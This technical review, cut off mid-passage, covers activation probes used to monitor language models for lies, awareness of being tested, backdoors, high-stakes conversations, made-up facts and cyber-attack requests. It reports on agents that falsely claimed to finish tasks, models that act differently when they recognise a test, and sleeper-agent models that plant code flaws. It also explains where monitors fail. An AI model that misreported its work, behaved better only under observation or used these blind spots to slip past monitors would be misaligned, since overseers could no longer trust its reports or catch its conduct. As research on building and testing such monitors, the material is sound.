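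Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that probes can do worse than chance on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. They trained probes for Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, on examples that included direct fabrications, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at the deeper of two layers. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. That probe reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

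| What the model lies about | Transferred probe | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, when told to | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to questions about hazardous knowledge | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its direction would give 0.87 on that set but reduce the first result from 0.84 to 0.16, and knowing when to reverse it would require labels. The effect may depend on the model, since a similar probe in Gemma 2 27B scored 0.35 on the same lies. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not help either, and the mixture was never the best of the training sets that Moustafa and colleagues compared.

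Ying and colleagues' truth probes transferred well between simple statements but failed on two datasets of lies that the team built. For the first, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then asked again after a user claiming expertise had stated an answer. They counted the model's new answer as a sycophantic lie if it had changed to match the user's. (The model could have been persuaded rather than flattering the user, and the label doesn't separate the two.) The second dataset tells the model to play a dishonest person, with almost the same instruction as the Apollo pairs, but here a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user asked for. Probes for ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both datasets. A probe trained on the second dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which means it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones.

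The labels in that second dataset depend heavily on how deception is defined. When a model told to say false things says something true, one researcher may call the reply honest and another a breach of the user's expectations. Natarajan and colleagues found the same ambiguity when a model playing a Boeing spokesperson admitted an awkward fact. The original probe flagged this truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not flag it.

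Failed transfer does not prove that a probe learned only the staging. The model may represent different kinds of lie along different directions, so a probe could detect one kind and miss another. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it worked on both of their kinds of lie, but its training data included labels for both.

### Agents that misreport their work

Labels can also come from comparing what a model says with what it did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. They added pressure to 477 task variants, for example a notice from an authority, a damaged file or a limit on searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported deleting all the ones requested. A language model checked the agent's report on each run against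 the record of its actions. Excluding runs where it reached no clear verdict, it judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's.

The auditor labelled a report as falsification if it contained an explicit claim that the record contradicted. This rule avoids guessing the model's intentions, but it can give a careless agent the same label as a dishonest one.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weights model, and trained probes on its activations. The probes were therefore trained on a model reading about the deception, not on the model that committed it. The transcript includes the tool results, so a probe could succeed by detecting a contradiction between those results and the report. Such a probe can still be a useful monitor, but it would not detect a lie if the transcript contained no evidence of it.

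The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative runs by Gemini models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 7 of the positives (18.9%). At 2% it detected 56.8%, and at 5% it detected all of them.

These figures are compatible because AUROC averages over every threshold. A value of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of the negatives outscore a positive. To catch a positive at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe must score it above about 99% of the negatives. If the same 2.1% of the negatives outscored every positive, the AUROC would still be 0.979, but the probe would catch no positives at a false positive rate of 2% and all of them at 5%.

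The same point can be made with areas. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false positive rate, and a perfect probe has an area of 1. Joining the reported points with straight lines gives the area that this probe loses:

```
false positive rate 0–1%:   0.01 × (1 − 0.0945)  =  0.0091
false positive rate 1–2%:   0.01 × (1 − 0.3785)  =  0.0062
false positive rate 2–5%:   0.03 × (1 − 0.7840)  =  0.0065
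false positive rate 5–100%:                         0

total  =  0.0218
```

The numbers subtracted from 1 are the average catch rates in each range. The resulting AUROC is about 0.978, close to the reported value. All the probe's errors fall in the first 5% of the range, which has little weight in the AUROC but is the only part that matters to someone who can tolerate few false alarms.

The calculation is approximate because Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn and catches per run. An agent takes many turns in a run, and each is a chance for a false alarm, so the share of honest runs that the probe flags could be higher than 1% or 2%. The catch rates also can't be compared directly with the 95% to 99% of the Apollo probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose their threshold on unrelated chat, where their probe's AUROC was above 0.998. They would presumably have caught fewer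 lies if they had allowed only 1% false positives among the honest replies in the same scenarios. (How many false alarms a deployed monitor produces also depends on how rare the target is, which comes up again with cyber-attack requests.)

### Probes for awareness of being tested

If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better because of it, the test result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. Some models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but a model could represent this without writing it down, so researchers have tried to detect that representation with probes.

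The usual training set contrasts prompts from tests with prompts from deployment, meaning ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built each probe from the difference between the average activations in the two contexts. With six datasets and 80 layers, this gave 480 probes, and they kept the best one from each dataset. They also compared the probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reused a synthetic contrast set from that work to fit probes on other models.

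Other researchers match the prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses only 16 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair have the same task, style, length and topic. One sounds like a request for help, and the other mentions a benchmark or test. This controls for length and layout, but the prompts still differ in whether they mention a test. A probe trained on such pairs could learn to detect those mentions rather than whether the model treats a prompt as a likely test without being told.

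Anthropic used a similar contrast in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 report on that model's safety testing. Anthropic generated prompts that framed a situation as a test, for example with the words "this is a test", and prompts that described the same situation without this framing. The probe was the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of prompts.

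The card's main figures on test awareness come from a second method, which turns activations into short descriptions in words, and from grading the model's own text, rather than from this probe. Anthropic applied both to conversations from automated tests of the model's behaviour, after removing those that mentioned evaluation or monitoring in the set-up. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. In most of the last group, the model had not said that it suspected a test. As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for programming, and found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns.

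Anthropic describes the probe as "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the descriptions in words. It used the probe mainly as a check on those descriptions, presenting four conversations that they had flagged and that also scored in the probe's top 5%. In one, a user of a fictional credit union hinted subtly at suicidal thoughts. The model responded as if to a real person, while the descriptions of its activations identified the exchange as a safety test. The weak correlation doesn't show which method is inaccurate, because no independent label records what the model took the situation to be. The June 2026 card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reports that more detailed measurements also found significant awareness of being tested, which the model does not always put into words.

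### Awareness or format

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) cites the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that test prompts tend to be longer and more structured than ordinary requests. It then uses their probe to choose rewrites of test prompts that score as more like deployment. If the probe mainly detects format, this procedure will select prompts with a casual format, whether or not the model still recognises them as tests.

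*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the two properties for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by using prompts from all four combinations of context (test or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual). The deployment prompts were ordinary user requests from a collection of chats, some of which a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual test prompts were opening lines from a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogue. Devbunova trained a standard probe only on benchmark questions and casual user requests of similar length, and a paired probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

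| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe seems to respond to layout rather than writing style. It failed in the same way as the sentiment probe that learned to detect English, and no held-out set of benchmark questions and casual requests could have revealed this.

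The success of the paired probe is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources as its training data, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. For instance, a language model had written all the user requests in benchmark format, while the real test questions came from existing benchmarks. The casual test prompts are also a weak stand-in for tests, because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test. When Devbunova tried both probes on two benchmarks of harmful requests, neither classified any prompt as a test, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found that their probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks.

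Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, the label would record whether a prompt comes from a test, not whether the model recognizes it as one. A probe that classified every prompt correctly might therefore be detecting clues that the model encodes but never combines into a representation of being tested.

Changing the activations gives some evidence that does not depend on such labels. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions derived from contrast pairs, including one from pairs in which an agent does or does not recognise a test. Mentions of being tested then became less frequent, and the model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because it cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, had smaller or insignificant effects. Suppressing a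 direction that represented only the layout of test prompts would probably not produce these changes, although suppressing one for general caution might.

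## High-stakes conversations: training labels written by a language model

The need for a new labelled dataset for every question matters less if labels are easy to produce. A language model can write thousands of examples in a few hours and label them too, so a developer who wants a new probe may only have to describe the property. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using conversations where a chatbot's answer could do serious harm.

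### Writing the dataset

Here, an interaction is high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. The probe picks out conversations that deserve a closer check, but doesn't evaluate the model's answers.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, certain words revealed which class a message belonged to. They therefore had GPT-4o first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of user and kind of impact. In one pair, a group of students finds dead fish near a chemical plant, and another group loses interest in a compost project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. The researchers varied the tone, length, style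 and language to keep these from becoming confounds.

Next, GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They also trained a classifier on word counts, which reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data using words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "minor" for low. They then removed the messages with the most telltale words. The final dataset had about 8,000 messages and took about three hours to generate.

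The rating prompt doesn't define "high-stakes" and instructs GPT-4o to use its prior knowledge. The labels therefore reflect GPT-4o's interpretation of the term.

### Probes and language models as monitors

For testing, McKenzie and colleagues used six existing collections: chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, records of tool use, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these as well, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous cases, leaving about 6,500 test examples, half of them high-stakes.

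They attached the probes to layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and compared six ways of pooling. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did best on the development data, and two other probes that use every token came close. Last-token probes consistently did badly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation.

The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the six real test collections. The table compares probes on three models with the same models prompted to classify the conversation. The paper gives two conflicting sets of averages for prompted models.

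| Model | Probe | Prompted, in the comparison of model sizes | Prompted, in the comparison with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | – | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 |

The largest prompted model beats its own probe in both sets, but whether the smallest does depends on which set is right. The researchers also fine-tuned four smaller models on the synthetic messages. The Llama-3.3-70B probe did better than Gemma-3-12B and the two models with one billion parameters, but worse than Llama-3.1-8B.

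Both methods missed many high-stakes conversations when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of them and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

The case for the probe is its cost. Ignoring a small term for attention, the paper's estimates are:

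```
attention probe:   2 × 8,192       ≈  16 thousand operations per token
Llama-3.1-8B:      2 × 8 billion   =  16 billion operations per token
Llama-3.3-70B:     2 × 70 billion  = 140 billion operations per token
```

The probe uses about a millionth of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter monitor. This figure excludes training and assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so getting its activations takes no extra compute. A developer can also combine the two by running the probe on everything and sending only uncertain cases to a language model. Using the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as using it on all of them.

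Some of the probe's mistakes come from words that the researchers had tried to control for. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when they removed the word "emergency". It also wrongly classified some very short social media posts, such as "What's the schedule?", as high-stakes.

Adding labelled examples from the real collections improved the probes considerably. As few as 32 raised the average AUROC, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available, so it reduced the need for real labels but did not replace them.

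### A backdoor probe from one contrast pair

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic needed only two examples to train a probe. They studied models with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that developers deliberately train into a model to appear only after a certain trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

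Both training texts contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The probe's direction was the last-token activation of the "no" text minus that of the "yes" text. Neither text mentioned code or a year, but the probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model began its answer. Similar questions and a set of 50 written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 0.99.

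The same method produced a direction that separated nothing when applied to the original model, which had no backdoor. In the backdoored model, the probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, so it wasn't just detecting the year. But other directions in that model also worked surprisingly well. Directions built from pairs of questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953.

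The researchers found a likely explanation in the middle layers, where activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that seemed to represent whether the backdoor was active. When one property dominates the activations like this, many directions overlap with it enough to detect it. They caution that planting the backdoor may have made the property so prominent, and that a model that developed a hidden goal by itself might not represent that goal this way.

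The two texts replaced only the training data. The researchers still needed prompts with and without the trigger to measure the AUROC, and they could write these because they had chosen the trigger themselves. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not have this test set or any labelled examples for choosing a threshold.

### Checking labels from a language model

Someone still has to decide what the label means and check whether the language model applied it correctly. McKenzie and colleagues annotated 20 examples from each test collection, with two people judging each one. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of examples and with each other on 78%. On the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, these figures fell to 75% and 58%. GPT-4o therefore seems a reasonable judge of a vague property. But it labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers acknowledge that the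 probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the property.

Researchers can check labels more strictly when the property is more factual. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a model had made up. To create the training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

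Errors like these also distort the test scores. Suppose a perfect probe is tested against labels with those two error rates, and the errors fall at random. Its measured AUROC would be

```
( share of "made up" labels that are right + share of "supported" labels that are right ) / 2
```

The result depends on how many items are made up, but it can't exceed about 0.82. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.87 on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. Either Claude's labels were more accurate on those answers than on the altered passages, or the probe reproduced some of Claude's mistakes, for instance by flagging real but obscure names. We can't determine which from a test set labelled by the same language model.

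As with probes for correct answers, a label can be right about the text but not match what the model represents, for instance when the model mistakes a spam email for a genuine one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) therefore asked the model about each email and used its answers to filter the data. This gives a fairer test of the probe, but it removes cases that a real spam filter would have to handle.

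### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. The probes answered three questions: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training data from prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The table gives AUROCs averaged over those four models.

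| Question | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Probes trained on real examples from the test distributions reached about 0.98 on all three questions, so the third is not inherently harder for a linear probe. To compare how quickly the probes learned, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the results on each test set:

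```
AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))
```

Here n is the number of examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls the curve's steepness. The probe makes half its total gain by the time it has m examples. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies but 164 for instructions.

The difference comes mostly from how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on other kinds. When the synthetic training data was of the same kind as the test set, a probe made half its gain after about 7 to 11 examples, whatever the question. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind of conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for an instruction-following probe. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, or by repeating an old answer after the user supplies a new document, and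 training on examples of one failure helps the probe less in detecting the other.

Checkervarty turns this into a rough planning rule:

```
R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)
```

A probe needs more examples from a mixed dataset than from one containing only the right kind of conversation. The predicted ratio depends on the number of kinds and on the transfer AUROC, which is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. With four kinds and a transfer AUROC of 0.98, the predicted ratio is about 1.1. With six kinds and a transfer AUROC of 0.80, it is 3, although the measured ratio for instructions was closer to 5. A developer can calculate the transfer AUROC from synthetic data alone, but has to list the kinds of conversation first.

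Knowing what the real conversations look like can matter more than the number of examples. For high-stakes situations, 80 examples from the detailed prompts gave a higher AUROC (0.92) than 590 from prompts that only defined the property (0.88). These counts exclude the labelled conversations that Checkervarty tested each probe on to decide when to stop training it. There were between 290 and 1,908 of these depending on the question, separate from the test sets but from the same sources.

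Prompting the model with a description of the task can also reduce the amount of labelled data a probe needs, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The prompt requires extra computation for every conversation, which offsets part of the computation the probe saves.

### Training on text from another source

Adding more synthetic examples does not always make a probe as accurate as one trained on real examples. When Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations of the same kind as the test set, the AUROCs approached 0.99 to 1.00. With synthetic conversations written to match that kind, the AUROCs levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. The study also cites Kirch and colleagues (2026), who found that the way researchers generate data matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply rather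 than its surface form. Deception is one example, and its training text often comes from a person or another model.

For detecting made-up facts, it seems to matter less which model wrote the training text. Obeso and colleagues trained one detector for Mistral Small on text by Llama-3.1-8B and another on Mistral's own text, and the two detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.02. They also retrained small parts of the model along with the detectors, so a plain linear probe might not transfer as well. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also reports that detectors work on trivia answers by other models, though patterns specific to the model that wrote the answer help.

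Performance fell more when the kind of text changed. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, no matter how many short answers they trained on. Short answers are much easier to label, but they were not an adequate substitute for long ones. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), detectors trained on one hallucination dataset had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in a second dataset, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the first dataset also contained summaries.

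Developers can reuse labelled text with a new model, but they have to fit the probe again. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of hallucination detector on three models with activations of the same length. Each detector worked well on the model it was trained for but performed close to chance on the other two.

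## Cyber-attack requests to Gemini: the datasets a deployed probe needs

A developer who puts a probe into a product can't choose the text it will run on. Users send one-line questions, long conversations and whole codebases, and very little of this text concerns the property the probe should detect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind dealt with this problem when detecting whether a user is asking for help with a cyber-attack. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini in its products.

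The question is hard because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. A security engineer may want to know how a past attack worked or whether some code has a flaw, and both requests resemble everyday programming questions. The probes also read only the user's input, so they can't use the model's answer to classify the request.

### Nine datasets for one question

Kramár and colleagues used four kinds of harmless text and five kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and a multi-turn conversation has several messages from the user.

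| Dataset | Right answer | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Harmless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | Harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Attack | Yes | No | Yes |
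| Long prompts with an attack request | Attack | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | Attack | No | No | Yes |
| Automatically generated jailbreaks | Attack | No | No | Yes |

Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short attacks and the short hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. In the attacks, the malicious purpose becomes clear only after several messages, while the hard negatives seem to be heading the same way but stay harmless. The ordinary short requests include real coding and chat traffic with personal details removed. The ordinary long prompts each combine a coding request with public code and average more than 900,000 tokens, as much text as several long novels.

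The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 multi-turn attacks. The paper's breakdown does not list the hard negatives separately. Most of the labelled data was used for testing. The test set had about 33,000 ordinary requests, because a false positive rate well below 1% is hard to measure on a few hundred examples.

The researchers kept the validation data different in kind from the test data, so that they would not tune the threshold to the text they later tested on. The ordinary training requests came from one Google product and the validation and test requests from another. The validation requests were all unrelated to coding, which was the subject of every test request. No prompt appeared in more than one split. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 contained a request that was also in the short training data, so the researchers excluded them and kept the other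 436.

The training data left out long prompts because of the cost, so evaluating on them tested whether a probe trained on short text also works on text hundreds of times longer.

### Combining scores from a million tokens

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Write xⱼ for the activation at token j and n for the number of tokens. The simplest probe in the study is the mean-pooled linear probe:

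```
score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b
```

This gives the same result as averaging the activations first and applying a linear probe to the average. It works on short requests but dilutes an attack in a long prompt. Suppose w·x is 8 for each of the 50 tokens in an attack request and −1 for every other token, and b is 0. By itself, the request scores 8. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it raises the average only to −0.9995, which no practical threshold could separate from the −1 of a harmless prompt.

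An attention probe learns which tokens to count more heavily. In the version that Kramár and colleagues used, a small neural network first transforms each activation, and two learned vectors, q and v, then set the token's weight and its score:

```
yⱼ    = network(xⱼ)
aⱼ    = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)
score = Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) + b
```

Each pair of vectors is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds their scores. This is no longer a linear probe. The small network can learn curved boundaries, and even without it the weights aⱼ depend on the activations, so the score isn't a fixed weighted sum of their entries.

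The extra flexibility of attention probes does not always help. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared them with simpler probes on two collections of datasets for the small models Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Probes that average over tokens beat last-token probes on the first collection and lost to them on the second. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on the first collection, while those with one head had mixed results there. On the second collection, eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though EleutherAI's design includes the last-token probe as a special case.

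Attention reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. A token whose q·y is 10 higher than the others' gets about 22,000 times the weight of each other token. That token gets 96% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2.4% in a prompt of 900,000.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments avoids this by looking at ten tokens at a time:

```
mₜ    = Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ     (both sums run over the ten tokens ending at t)
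score = largest mₜ + b
```

Text outside a window doesn't affect that window's average, because the part of aⱼ that depends on the whole prompt cancels out. In the earlier example, a window inside the attack request would score 8 however much code surrounded it. Taking the largest value is another nonlinear step, so this probe is further from linear than the attention probe.

The drawback is that a long prompt has many windows, and a single window that scores too high causes a false alarm. If one window in a million scored too high by chance, and the windows were independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of setting off the probe. Some other probes in the study had this problem. One that took the highest single-token score for each of its 20 heads caught every long attack, but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

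### Results on short and long prompts

For each type of probe, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify each request. The table gives some of the results in percent. The first three columns of figures are false positive rates, and the next two are the shares of attacks missed.

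| Monitor | Ordinary short | Short hard negatives | Ordinary long | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01 | 16.78 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.07 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.04 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
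| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

The mean-pooled linear probe caught 86% of the short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, a failure that testing on short requests alone would not have revealed. The selected probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though it had not been trained on any long prompts.

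The second row uses a method from an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues). The method scores each token with a linear probe, keeps a moving average in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the average's highest value. In the Gemini tests, this fixed the misses on long prompts but caused many false alarms, including on 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives, compared with 11% for the selected probe. That difference is large even though there were probably only 61 of these conversations, since their reported rates are all multiples of 1/61.

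The comparison may somewhat understate how well linear probes can perform. On a separate group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work on the same data. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. Better training might therefore improve the linear probe's results on short prompts, but it would be less likely to fix its results on long ones, where averaging itself is the problem.

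The selected probe did worse on multi-turn attacks, missing 26% of them, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose it after comparing the test results of all the probes, so its error on new data is probably a little higher than its test error.

### How the errors are weighted

The last column of the table is a weighted average of nine error rates, one for each dataset. False alarms on ordinary traffic count most, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. The paper's formula gives these a weight of 50, false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2 and missed attacks a weight of 5. The published errors, however, match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. For the mean-pooled linear probe, the calculation is:

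```
ordinary traffic:   50 × (1.05 + 0.50)                             =   77.5
hard negatives:      2 × (11.41 + 8.20)                            =   39.2
missed attacks:      2 × (13.69 + 99.13 + 63.32 + 70.48 + 47.56)   =  588.4

weighted error = 705.1 / (2×50 + 2×2 + 5×2) = 705.1 / 114 = 6.18
```

With the printed weight of 5, the error would be about 12.3% for this probe, 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. Their order stays the same.

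Other choices do change the ranking. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues give missed attacks a fifth of the weight they have in the main formula and choose the thresholds again. The selected probe then has an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash. The probe benefits because they can adjust its threshold to suit the new weights, while a prompted model only answers yes or no. With the higher threshold, the probe flags 0.21% of ordinary requests but misses almost 17% of short attacks. Which monitor is better therefore depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept to catch one more attack.

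### The cost of training on long prompts

Adding long examples to the attention probe's training data cut its miss rate on long attacks from 88% to about 1%, slightly lower than the selected probe's. However, training then required 22 times as much compute.

Most of this cost comes from moving data. At 4,096 entries per token and two bytes per entry, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 7.4 gigabytes. The full set of long-context activations did not fit into the memory of the researchers' accelerator chips, so they had to keep loading parts of it during training.

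This would be practical for one final probe but not for a project that tries thousands of designs. Kramár and colleagues ran such a search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the final one reached a weighted error of 2.53%. The researchers trained that design only on short prompts, but labelled long prompts still influenced the result because AlphaEvolve had used some to score its designs.

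Changing how the probe pools tokens therefore made most of the long training examples unnecessary for this question. The researchers still needed long test examples to tell which designs worked.

### One attack in 10,000 requests

False positive and false negative rates don't tell a developer how many of the flagged requests are real attacks. That also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that the selected probe has the error rates it had on short test requests, with 0.7% false positives and 8.58% misses. In a million requests:

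```
attacks:             100 × 0.9142      ≈     91 flagged
harmless requests:   999,900 × 0.007   ≈  6,999 flagged

share of flags that are real attacks = 91 / (91 + 6,999) ≈ 1.3%
```

The probe raises about 77 false alarms for every real attack it catches. If the product refused every flagged request, nearly 7,000 harmless requests would go unanswered. Staff who reviewed the flagged requests instead would spend almost all their time on harmless ones.

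Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks to only 1.4%. Reducing false positives helps much more. The higher threshold from the appendix raises the share to 3.8%, although the probe then misses twice as many attacks. For half the flags to be real at the original miss rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000. A developer would struggle to verify such a rate, because a probe that achieved it would flag only about three of the 33,000 ordinary requests in the test set.

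The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the flagged requests would be attacks. The ordinary requests in the test set were all about coding, so the false positive rate on other traffic may differ.

### Running costs and cascades

When attacks are rare, most of a prompted language model's flags would also be false. At the error rates in the table, about 3% of Flash's flags would be real attacks. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than language models with comparable accuracy.

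An attention probe might seem to lose this advantage on long prompts, since every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. In fact it can update its result without going back. Let s be the new token's q·y and u its v·y. For each head, the probe keeps a running total Z and a running average A:

```
new Z = Z + exp(s)
new A = A + (exp(s) / new Z) × (u − A)
```

It can then discard the token's activation. The total work grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the memory needed stays constant. The rolling-window probe also has to keep the last ten tokens' results.

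A cascade, like the one that McKenzie and colleagues tested on high-stakes conversations, sends only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds to decide which cases those are:

```
score ≤ t₁          harmless
t₁ < score < t₂     the language model decides
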